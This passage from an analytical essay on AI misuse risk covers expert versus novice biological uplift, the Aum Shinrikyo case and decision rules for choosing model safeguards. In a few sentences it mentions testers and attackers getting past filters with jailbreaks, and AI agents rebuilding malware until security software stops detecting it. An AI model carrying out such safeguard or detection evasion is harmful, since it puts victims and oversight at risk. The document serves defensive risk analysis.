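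The physician and journalist Céline Gounder asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, what the five cases meant (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Koblentz thought the scientists' secrecy could be a sign of a weapons programme, but could also mean that they wanted the best tools for their careers. To tell the difference, he would look at their publications, funding and institutions, and at any other evidence that the country had such a programme. A developer can see little of this in a chat log.

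People who mean no harm can still do part of a weapons programme's work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive science. An estimate that counted only people with harmful intentions would have missed most of them.

### Whether experts need the help

The strongest objection to concentrating on highly capable attackers is that they may need AI least. Here is another invented example, with one expert and ten less skilled attackers:

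| Attackers | Chance of success each, without AI | Chance of success each, with AI | Expected successes added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Ten less skilled people | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With AI, the expert accounts for two-thirds of the expected successes (0.20 out of 0.30) but only 18 per cent of the uplift (0.02 out of 0.11). A safeguard that denied help to the other ten but not the expert would prevent 82 per cent of the uplift.

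The three-class example does not show this because it counts all of its risk as uplift. If its persistent attacker already had a 0.18 chance of success without the model, the model would add only 0.02. The 100-hour safeguard would then prevent 91 per cent of the uplift even with one such attacker every year, the same result as making persistent attackers ten times rarer in the original example.

I don't think anyone should rely on the objection without checking two things, however.

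The table gives every success equal weight. If the expert's attack would kill five times as many people as any of the others', the expert would account for slightly more of the added harm than the other ten combined. AI could also make an expert's attack deadlier without making it more likely to succeed. If the expert's chance stayed at 0.18 but the deaths doubled, the added harm would equal 0.18 extra successes, twice what the other ten add.

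At a meeting summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), several specialists thought that chatbots lower the barriers for many people, while others worried more that specialised biological design tools would raise the ceiling on what sophisticated groups can do. Tests that measure how many people complete a known task can detect lowered barriers but not a raised ceiling.

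### Who gains most

AI helps novices a great deal on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken with only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

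Laboratory work has been harder to improve with AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made no clear difference to whether novices completed the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the models. Many people concluded that novices lacked practical skill and that no chatbot could give it to them.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice was also to blame for the lack of uplift. One task was to choose and join pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the practical step was therefore 41 per cent, compared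 with 21 per cent when all 56 are counted.

The 29 may have been the most able participants, so better advice might not have helped the rest as much. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. Novices would therefore probably do better with current models than they did in the trial.

People with some training may gain more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that university-level knowledge of biology helps users ask precise questions and judge the answers. It also suggests that specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

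Anthropic's tests of its newest models partly support this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outscored all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

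The generalists' taking the top two places is weaker evidence than it sounds that they had overtaken specialists, because it would happen one time in five if all six teams were equally good. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. Anthropic thinks the specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model missed.

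Newer models do seem to give experts more help. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. In the September tests, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet scored one of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

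OpenAI found a similar limit in November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which two leading pandemic experts used GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual restrictions. The experts found the model weak at coming up with new biological threats from open-ended questions.

Saving time may not make an expert much more dangerous. Suppose a weapons project takes three years, or about 750 working days, and AI saves 70 days of planning. If the rest is laboratory work that AI doesn't speed up, AI shortens the project by only about 9 per cent.

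AI may have a larger effect on how many people can do an expert's work than on what existing experts can do. In the calculation with a billion users, 1,000 capable people led to one attempt a century. If AI brought another 10,000 people up to the same level, and they were just as likely to want mass deaths and to try, there would be an attempt about every nine years, even if AI gave existing experts almost no help.

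Something like this already seems to be happening with cyberattacks. Anthropic's September account of misuse describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several separate criminals and a state espionage operator. Each sustained attacks on many victims that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. But skilled attackers gained too. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security software was detecting its malware, then rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show who gains most on average. SaferAI's risk models showed no uniform pattern between low-skill and high-skill attackers.

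### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical example of a rare, well-resourced attacker. In the early 1990s the cult had roughly 10,000 members in Japan, including graduates in chemistry, biology and medicine, and by most estimates it had hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse, and members had already murdered opponents of the cult.

The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried about ten times to spread anthrax or a bacterial toxin and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody that way. It had more success with nerve gas, which killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen in the Tokyo subway the next year. Thousands more needed treatment. The cult had wanted to kill far more people, but the plant it built to make nerve gas by the tonne never worked properly.

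Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a study that the Center for a New American Security published in 2011. The cult had given its weapons work to a few trusted insiders, who were educated but had little experience with the tasks. Secrecy made it hard for them to get outside help. Their biological material was harmless or too weak, and they prepared the subway attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid. The gas was impure, and they spread it crudely.

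Aum had plenty of money and members and was persistent, but it was not highly skilled in the relevant work. The argument that the most capable attackers need AI least therefore fits a state laboratory much better than a rich cult with inexperienced scientists. That argument is also part of Anthropic's case for leaving out state programmes.

A current model without safeguards could have given Aum's scientists advice they couldn't safely ask anyone else for, but it might also have misled them. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 made over-optimistic plans and presented guesses as figures, and that people who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors. A model also couldn't have given the cult more time before the police arrived.

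The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 fit the argument better. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who worked with anthrax, and someone with that expertise would have needed little help from a chatbot.

### What so few cases can support

Suppose that Aum is the only group of its kind in the past 50 years, and that such groups appear at a constant average rate. The usual 95 per cent range for that rate then runs from about one group in 2,000 years to one in nine years. At those rates, the 100-hour safeguard in the three-class example leaves between 0.0001 and 0.022 expected catastrophes a year, a more than 200-fold difference. There are reasonable arguments for and against counting the anthrax letters as a second case, which would double the central estimate.

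Aum's failures are weak evidence of how likely another group would be to succeed. If the ten biological attempts had been independent, their failure would rule out a success rate above about 26 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the same few people made all ten attempts, with much the same faulty material, so the failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which surviving several turns doesn't mean that the gun is empty.

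The case shows that money, persistence and a wish to kill don't guarantee success, and that a group with all three can exist in a peaceful country and work on weapons for years before the police stop it. Both facts are good evidence and deserve some weight. But the case can't supply a probability that is accurate to within a factor of ten, particularly for a group with access to AI, since no such group is in the record.

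### How each approach goes wrong

Someone who reasons from the worst case can easily forget to ask what the attacker could do without the model. If a red team of experts produces a workable plan with an AI system's help, the danger may come from the experts' own skill. Only a comparison with similar experts working without the system can show how much the system added. In the example of the expert and the ten less skilled attackers, a developer that concentrated on stopping the expert could spend its whole budget on preventing 0.02 expected successes and do nothing about the 0.09 expected from the others.

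Probabilistic estimates can understate the risk from rare, highly capable attackers by averaging them with the rest. In the three-class example, the 40-hour safeguard leaves 0.3 expected catastrophes a year, because the committed and persistent attackers all have more than 40 hours to spend. But the 111 attackers would spend 2,000 hours in total, or about 18 each, so an analyst who modelled them all as average attackers would conclude that the safeguard stops everybody. The analyst can avoid this mistake by keeping the classes separate, but only after recognising that the rare class exists.

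Averaging experts' ratings can also understate the risk from skilled attackers. Two of the three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 thought it was as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of 0. If they differed because some people are better at getting help from the model, the high scores are a better guide than the average to what a skilled attacker could do.

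The panels may also be too small to include the most capable users. In its review of Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that the tests involving people may have used fewer than ten experts. If one expert in 20 could get far more out of a model than the rest, a panel of nine would have a 63 per cent chance of including none of them, while a service with thousands of expert users would almost certainly have some.

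## Choosing safeguards when the mix of attackers is unknown

A developer that doesn't know how many highly capable attackers exist can still choose safeguards using one of several decision rules. To apply these rules, the developer needs only a list of what might happen and an estimate of the loss in each case.

### A table of losses

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a model. It expects to face mostly casual attackers, many skilled attackers or one elite attacker. It can add light safeguards, add strong ones, or restrict access to organisations it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. These are its estimates of the loss in each case:

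| Option | Mostly casual attackers | Many skilled attackers | One elite attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Strong safeguards | 10 | 15 | 55 |
| Restricted access | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Each loss includes the benefits that harmless users forgo because of the safeguard. These are 2 under light safeguards, 10 under strong safeguards and 30 under restricted access, whoever the attackers are. The rest is the expected harm from misuse once those attackers have adapted to the safeguard. The developer has therefore already allowed for clever attackers and is unsure only which column is correct.

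Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree on rejecting an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. This eliminates none of the developer's options here, because each is the best one in some column.

A developer that trusted its probabilities would choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If it assigned probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to the three columns, light safeguards would have an expected loss of 0.90 × 2 + 0.08 × 40 + 0.02 × 60 = 6.2. The expected loss would be 11.3 for strong safeguards and 30.1 for restricted access, so the developer would choose light safeguards.

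### Minimax loss

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. If L(d, s) is the loss from option d when the mix of attackers is s, the developer looks for the d that achieves

minimum over d of the maximum over s of L(d, s)

The largest possible loss is 60 with light safeguards, 55 with strong safeguards and 35 with restricted access, so the developer restricts access. Wald thought the rule reasonable when probabilities don't exist or the decision-maker doesn't know them, as Manski recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019).

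A developer that follows this rule acts as if an opponent will choose the column after seeing which safeguards it has picked. That describes fairly well how an attacker chooses a jailbreak. But nobody arranges the population of attackers to hurt the developer, so it is a poor account of why there would be one elite attacker instead of many casual ones. Weak safeguards may attract some attackers, but the case for assuming the worst about attackers' methods is still much stronger than the case for assuming the worst about their mix.

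The rule also gives an improbable column as much influence as a probable one. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that it is equivalent to maximising expected utility with extreme aversion to risk, so the worst case determines the choice however improbable it is. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can make evidence useless. If two years of records made an elite attacker seem ten times less likely, the developer in the example would still restrict access. Only evidence that removed the elite attacker from the table, or changed the losses, could change that decision.

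Harm that the developer can't affect may also change the choice. Suppose many skilled attackers would do an extra 50 of damage with another company's model, whatever this developer does. The middle column becomes 90, 65 and 80, and these are now the largest losses for the three options. The developer therefore switches from restricted access to strong safeguards, although the differences between its options are the same as before. A developer that uses minimax loss should therefore count only uplift, not harm that would happen anyway.

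### Minimax regret

Savage's alternative, from 1951, is to compare each option with the best one for the attackers who actually turn up. The shortfall is the regret:

R(d, s) = L(d, s) − minimum over all options d′ of L(d′, s)

The developer then chooses the d that achieves

minimum over d of the maximum over s of R(d, s)

The smallest losses in the three columns are 2, 15 and 35. Subtracting them gives:

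| Option | Mostly casual | Many skilled | One elite | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Strong safeguards | 8 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Restricted access | 28 | 15 | 0 | 28 |

The developer chooses strong safeguards, which can fall no more than 20 short of the best choice in hindsight. Restricted access does worst because it would needlessly deprive many people of the model if the attackers turned out to be casual.

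Harm that is the same under every option cancels out when regrets are calculated, so the extra 50 of damage from another company's model would make no difference. This is one reason planners like the rule. Britain's National Grid has used it to decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce, and other planners have proposed it for flood defences and waste management. Anderson and Zachary add that public bodies want a clear procedure that nobody can accuse of favouring particular firms.

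Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where every cost was a random number between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 with minimax loss and 0.329 with minimax regret. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would have averaged 0.325, only slightly less than with minimax regret. The result is less informative about misuse, where the scenarios may be far from equally likely and the losses are not random.

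Under minimax regret, a decision-maker who can divide people between two options will often do so. The share for one option is the largest regret of the other, divided by the sum of the two largest regrets. Suppose the developer's only options were light safeguards, with a largest regret of 25, and restricted access, with a largest regret of 28. It would put 28/53 of users, or about 53 per cent, under light safeguards and the rest under restricted access. If losses were proportional to these shares, the largest regret would fall to about 13.

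Manski developed this result for cases such as doctors assigning treatments, where patients don't choose their group. An elite attacker would sign up for the version with light safeguards, so most of the benefit would disappear. A developer can still give different people different access, but it has to make the version with light safeguards hard for attackers to get.

### An option that nobody chooses

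Now suppose somebody suggests delaying the release. Delay forgoes 50 of benefits, but it gives the rest of society time to prepare, which is worth nothing against casual attackers, 5 against skilled ones and 45 against an elite one. Its losses are therefore 50, 45 and 5. The smallest loss in the last column falls from 35 to 5, which changes the regrets:

| Option | Mostly casual | Many skilled | One elite | Largest regret |
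|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 0 | 25 | 55 | 55 |
| Strong safeguards | 8 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Restricted access | 28 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Delay | 48 | 30 | 0 | 48 |

Adding the option of a delay makes the developer switch from strong safeguards to restricted access, even though it doesn't choose to delay and the other two options haven't changed. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought an undesirable option shouldn't influence the choice among the others, a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

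The behaviour looks odder still when the options are compared in pairs, because delay beats each of the other three but loses when all four are available. If delay and restricted access were the only options, their largest regrets would be 20 and 30, so the developer would delay. The developer would also choose delay over strong safeguards, where the largest regrets would be 40 and 50, and over light safeguards, where they would be 48 and 55.

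People can exploit this. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable extra option. A product manager who wants light safeguards could add a reckless launch to the original three options. Nobody would choose the launch, which would gain 23 if the attackers were casual (a loss of −23) and lose 60 otherwise. But the largest regrets would become 25 for light safeguards, 33 for strong ones, 53 for restricted access and 45 for the reckless launch, so the minimax-regret rule would select light safeguards.

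One reply from defenders of minimax regret is that an extra option can affect the choice only if it would be the best option in some scenario. If delay had losses of 50, 45 and 40, it would not be best in any scenario, so the regrets of the other options would stay the same and the developer would keep its strong safeguards. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) lists this weaker form of independence among the axioms that characterise minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this axiom protects the rule from decoys, which are options plainly worse than another option and included only to make that option look good. The product manager therefore has to claim that the reckless launch would gain 23 against casual attackers, and colleagues can ask for evidence.

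Manski replies that breaking Chernoff's principle isn't bad in itself, and that critics should show how it makes people worse off. If minimax regret selects a single option, no other option does at least as well in every case and better in some. The economist Amartya Sen also argued that nobody can judge such principles without considering the context of the decision. In the example, the possibility of delay is relevant because it shows that most of the loss from an elite attacker is avoidable. That is a reason to think harder about delay, but it is hard to see why it should favour restricted access over strong safeguards.

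Another remedy is to measure regret against the median option in each column instead of the best one, which reduces the influence of extreme proposals. With the reckless launch on the list, the developer would then keep its strong safeguards, though only by 4 to 5 over light ones. Adding delay instead would produce a tie between strong safeguards and restricted access, so the remedy is only partial. Anderson and Zachary also prove that, with at least three options, any rule that judges options by their ordinary regrets, responds smoothly to those regrets and satisfies the full principle of independence must amount to minimising expected loss for some set of probabilities. Using such a rule would return the developer to the problem of choosing probabilities for an unknown mix of attackers.

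The developer can settle the list of options before anyone calculates regrets and require a reason for including each one. That makes manipulation harder, but the choice between two safeguards can still depend on which other options are on the list.

### Using the probabilities that the evidence allows

Most developers know something about the probabilities, even if they can't give exact ones. An uncertainty set is the range of probability distributions that the available evidence doesn't rule out. If P is that set, and p(s) is the probability that a distribution p gives to mix s, the developer can look for the d that achieves

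minimum over d of the maximum over p in P of Σ p(s) L(d, s)

where the sum covers every mix s. For each option, the developer finds the most damaging distribution in the set and calculates the expected loss. It then chooses the option with the smallest result. Brown and Cox recommended a method of this kind for terrorism. The choice depends on how much the developer knows:

| What the developer knows | Light | Strong | Restricted | Choice |
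|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 | 6.2 | 11.3 | 30.1 | Light |
| Many skilled attackers: at most 0.30; one elite attacker: at most 0.10 | 19.2 | 16.0 | 30.5 | Strong |
| Mostly casual is at least as likely as many skilled, which is at least as likely as one elite | 34.0 | 26.7 | 31.7 | Strong |
| Nothing | 60 | 55 | 35 | Restricted |

This is ordinary expected loss when the set contains a single distribution, and minimax loss when it contains every possible distribution. The third row, which follows a suggestion by Anderson and Zachary, is the most encouraging for AI developers. A developer that can only rank the three mixes, without giving a number for any of them, can still reject both light safeguards and restricted access.

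In this table, each set has one distribution that is worst for all three options, because every option loses more as attackers become more capable. Using the set is therefore the same as using cautious inputs in an ordinary risk estimate. But delay, the fourth option, does worst when the attackers are casual, so no single set of inputs is cautious for all four. The developer has to find the worst distribution for each option separately.

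The method also avoids Chernoff's objection, because each option's score doesn't depend on the alternatives. Adding or removing options therefore never changes how the others rank by worst expected value, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains.

The difficult part is justifying the limits of the set. Manski shows how several weak sources can together give a narrow range. Suppose three clinicians' records put their patients' survival rate at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1 respectively. If all the patients have the same chance of survival, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The second and third clinicians' records are enough to give this result, even though the first clinician's range is the narrowest of the three.

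A developer could combine expert surveys, past plots and its own records of banned accounts in the same way. The result would be reliable only if these sources all measured the same thing, and they probably don't, since records of banned accounts mostly cover clumsy attackers. If the developer considers a narrower set of attacker mixes than the evidence justifies, the set may exclude the true mix, just as a bad point estimate would.

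### Break-even analysis

Another way to avoid choosing a probability is to calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the developer has ruled out many skilled attackers, and p is the probability that it faces an elite attacker instead of casual ones. Light safeguards have an expected loss of 2 + 58p, and restricted access has one of 30 + 5p. They are equal when

p = (30 − 2) ÷ (58 − 5) = 28 ÷ 53 ≈ 0.53

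The top of the fraction is the extra cost of restricting access, and the bottom is the extra harm it prevents if the attacker is elite. The developer should choose light safeguards below 0.53 and restricted access above it.

In this version, strong safeguards are not the best choice for any value of p. Choosing at random, with a 3/4 chance of light safeguards and a 1/4 chance of restricted access, would have a lower expected loss in both cases (9 against 10 with casual attackers, and about 54 against 55 with an elite one). A developer using minimax regret would still choose strong safeguards. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example to refute the idea that minimax rules are roughly the same as giving every scenario equal weight.

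A break-even figure can be easier to debate than a point estimate. Three advisers who put the chance of an elite attacker at 1, 10 and 40 per cent can all agree on light safeguards without changing their estimates, because all three are below the break-even figure of 53 per cent. If a fourth adviser says 60 per cent, that disagreement affects the decision. People who don't know how to estimate a probability can also often say whether it is above or below a given figure.

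The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw US federal regulation from 2009 to 2012, recommends the method when regulators can't quantify a rule's benefits. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) discusses a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The government expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, and the benefits it could measure came to $265 million to $396 million. Under most assumptions the gap was at least $200 million, so regulators had to judge whether the unmeasured benefits were worth that much. They approved the rule partly because the victims of reversing cars are often small children, sometimes killed by their own parents.

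Sunstein suggests checking such judgements against upper and lower limits, or against similar cases that people have already valued. If neither is available, officials should state what they don't know and the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost.

*Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) applies the method to a counterterrorism proposal to require stricter identity documents at US land borders. Using a model built for insurers, it estimates expected losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would have to cut those losses by 7 to 13 per cent to justify its cost, or by 14 to 26 per cent if the true risk were half as large.

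They used the total risk from thousands of possible attacks, so that attacks moved to another target would still count. But their result shows only what a regulation "needs to achieve", and nobody had shown that checking documents would cut terrorism by even 7 per cent.

Break-even analysis can also suggest that a security measure is not worth its cost. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart consider what the extra trillion dollars the United States spent on domestic security in the decade after September 2001 would have had to achieve to be worthwhile. They conclude that the increase was excessive and accuse officials of focusing on worst cases and neglecting probabilities.

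A break-even figure is only as accurate as the loss estimates used to calculate it. If an elite attacker would do ten times as much harm under either option, the threshold falls from 53 to 5.3 per cent, and two of the three advisers who agreed on light safeguards would want restricted access instead. The figure is also harder to state when there are more possibilities. If the chance of many skilled attackers is 20 per cent, light safeguards are best when the chance of an elite attacker is below about 11 per cent, strong safeguards when it is between about 11 and 48 per cent, and restricted access when it is higher.

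### Security games with unknown attackers

Researchers who study security games, in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker responds, have tried all of these approaches. Many of these researchers give the defender a probability for each type of attacker and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) does this for networks of small energy sources that an operator runs as one power station. The defender starts with beliefs about the attacker's profile and updates them based on the attacks it detects.

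Other methods assume less about the attackers. *Scalable Distributional Robustness in a Class of Non Convex Optimization with Guarantees* (2022) gives a method for a defender who has seen a sample of attackers but doesn't know how common each type is, and so wants a plan that is robust to errors in the sample. In *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Sayin and Başar work out what information a defender should let an attacker see, including when the attacker's aims follow the worst possible distribution. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes an algorithm for planning patrols against poachers. It minimises the largest regret when the defender knows only a range for the value poachers place on each target.

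The worst case is harder to define when there are several defenders. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) point out in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* that the worst case for one defender may be good for another. If an attacker is choosing between two companies' models, each company's worst case is that the attacker chooses its own. If both companies plan for their own worst case, they make contradictory assumptions about the same attacker. Mutzari and colleagues instead assume that the attacker usually picks roughly the best target but may be slightly wrong about which one is best. Small errors in the defenders' estimates then lead to small changes in the predicted attack, whereas in the standard model a tiny error can change which target the attacker is predicted to choose.

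A defender facing repeated attacks can learn from them without knowing much about who is responsible. Chen and colleagues show that their defender's average regret shrinks at the same rate even when the defender sees only the total result of each round, and not the number or types of attackers. Savage's version of regret is more useful for a catastrophe that may happen only once, because it applies to a single decision, while theirs adds up over many rounds.

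### A cryptography model with an unknown budget

*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (Kouam, Rass and colleagues, April 2026) uses minimax regret to choose defences against an attacker whose budget the defender doesn't know. The defender divides its systems among eight cryptographic algorithms, subject to limits on computing time, memory and other resources. The attacker sees which algorithm protects a given system, then chooses the most profitable combination of attacks that the budget allows. The defender's score rises with the value of what stays secure and falls with the cost of running the algorithms.

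Kouam and colleagues considered budgets of 11, 15, 20, 25 and 30. For each one they calculated the defender's best plan, and then how that plan would do if the true budget were different. The scores in this table follow from their results:

| Plan | Score if the budget is 11 | Score if the budget is 30 | Largest regret over all five budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a budget of 11 | 70.2 | 15.0 | 4.2 |
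| Best for a budget of 30 | 43.9 | 19.1 | 26.3 |
| Minimax regret | 66.9 | 15.8 | 3.3 |

In this model, a larger attacker budget never helps the defender, so the plan for a budget of 30 is also the minimax-loss plan. Compared with that plan, the minimax-regret plan scores 3.3 lower against the strongest attacker and 23 higher against the weakest, which makes it the better choice unless the defender is nearly sure that the attacker is strong. But planning for the weakest attacker does almost as well as the minimax-regret plan, so most of the advantage comes from not planning only for the strongest.

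A plan with low regret can still leave the systems unsafe, because regret only measures how much worse the plan does than the best available one. Against an attacker with a budget of 25 or 30, an attack succeeds about 67 per cent of the time under the minimax-regret plan and about 63 per cent under the best available plan.

The exact figures are unreliable. Kouam and colleagues estimated many of the inputs themselves, and their plan gives 40 per cent of the weight to SHA-256, which produces fingerprints of data and can't encrypt a message. They also record the computing steps each attack needs as a power of two, so that 13 means 2¹³ steps, but then add these exponents when an attacker combines attacks, which greatly overstates the computation needed. Two attacks of 2¹² and 2¹³ steps take about 12,000 steps together, but the model counts them as 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The method would work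 equally well with better inputs, and a developer could replace computing steps with the hours or money that attackers might spend on a jailbreak.

### Robust decision making

All of these rules start with a fixed list of options. Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, uses the analysis to improve the options. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in thousands of possible futures, without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They look for what the futures where the plan fails have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and repeat.

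For AI misuse, the analysts might vary the number of skilled attackers, their patience and the time before somebody publishes a jailbreak. If strong safeguards failed badly only when an elite attacker wanted help with one kind of virology, the developer could restrict that ability and leave the rest of the model open. It could also start with strong safeguards and decide in advance what evidence would make it restrict access, though this works only for a hosted model. Neither plan is in the original table, and either might be better than all three options there.

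### What the rules leave to the developer

A developer can't use any of these rules to decide which attackers to put in the table. Manski describes the list of possibilities as one of "known unknowns", and says that decision theory doesn't address possibilities that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's mistake with its contractors was an omission of this kind. A developer that left out people who already had unfiltered access could have followed any of the rules perfectly without protecting itself against those people.

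Rules that avoid probabilities can be especially sensitive to which scenarios are on the list. If the developer in the example removed the elite attacker, minimax loss would lead it to choose strong safeguards instead of restricted access. If the developer could adjust only one thing, such as how strict a filter is, a result proved by Anderson and Zachary implies that, under fairly general conditions, at most two scenarios would determine the minimax setting, even from a list of a hundred. They warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may only be replacing them with an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios. Whoever decides how extreme to make the elite attacker may therefore, in effect, choose the safeguards.

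The rules don't supply the losses either. If the harm from an elite attacker were just over 20 per cent higher under every option than in the table, minimax regret would lead to restricted access instead of strong safeguards. Nobody can estimate the harm from an unprecedented attack that accurately. The developer also has to decide whose losses to count. Restricted access reduces the company's revenue and deprives users of a useful tool, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on people who have never used the model. A table that counted only the company's own losses could make light safeguards look best in every column.

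## Why practitioners still disagree

Two practitioners can agree on every figure in a table of losses and still disagree about whether a developer has shown that its model is safe. Better evidence could settle disagreements about facts, but no test can settle those that arise because people are asking different questions or value outcomes differently.

### Different questions

When testers get past a filter, they learn that somebody with their skill and time can do it. They can't tell from this whether releasing the model would increase harm in the world, because that also depends on bans, what other models offer and how difficult the rest of the attack is.

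Suppose one attacker in five gets past a filter, and 99 of every 100 who do then fail at the laboratory work. A security engineer can correctly report that the filter is broken, and a risk analyst can correctly report that it cuts the share of attackers who succeed from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026), a security engineer, concludes that it is "not practical" to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, because guardrails on hosted models are only modestly effective and these users can turn to open models anyway. Rescorla argues that society should concentrate on the downstream effects of misuse, not that developers should withhold their models. For cyberattacks, that could mean repairing vulnerable software faster. A risk analyst could accept all of this and still want the guardrails, because they stop less sophisticated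 users.

The two sides can resolve much of this disagreement, which isn't factual, by writing down the exact claim before anyone tests it. "An expert needs at least seven hours to get round this filter" and "releasing this assistant adds at most ten expected deaths a year" need different evidence. Once both claims are written down, people can argue about the factual question of how much protection each of the other obstacles to misuse gives.

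### Habits from different fields

People also bring assumptions from the fields they trained in:

| Field | Does someone cause failures on purpose? | Past failures to learn from | Usual habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Yes | Many published attacks on ciphers | Reject a cipher once someone finds a practical attack |
| Fraud prevention | Yes | A great many, mostly small | Accept some losses and reduce the largest |
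| Nuclear accident safety | No | Few accidents, but many failures of parts | Calculate the risk of an accident from its parts |
| Counterterrorism | Yes | Few, some of them terrible | Combine intelligence with expert judgement |

Each habit suits its own field but causes problems when people apply it in another. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to apply the nuclear and aerospace method to AI and explain why it doesn't transfer easily. An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power network from the known failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

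Their solution is to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and to record the assumptions behind each choice. These bands reflect the uncertainty better than precise guesses do, but they may be too broad to settle an argument. If the limit is a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 and the estimate lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, both sides can claim its support.

How closely a particular kind of AI misuse resembles fraud or terrorism is a factual question. Phishing with AI is frequent and each success does limited damage, so experience with fraud is a good guide. An attempt to start an epidemic is more like terrorism, and counterterrorism analysts have argued for years about whether to put probabilities on terrorists' choices. A fraud specialist and a counterterrorism specialist may therefore each be right about a different kind of misuse. They could find out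 by asking, for each kind, how often it happens, how much damage one success does, whether the defender sees failed attempts, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

### Which mistake is worse

A filter can make two mistakes. It can allow a request that contributes to a catastrophe, or block one that would have done some good. Let p be the chance that a request would lead to a catastrophe if the model answered it, H the harm of that catastrophe and B the loss from blocking a harmless request. Blocking is the better choice when

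p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B ÷ (B + H)

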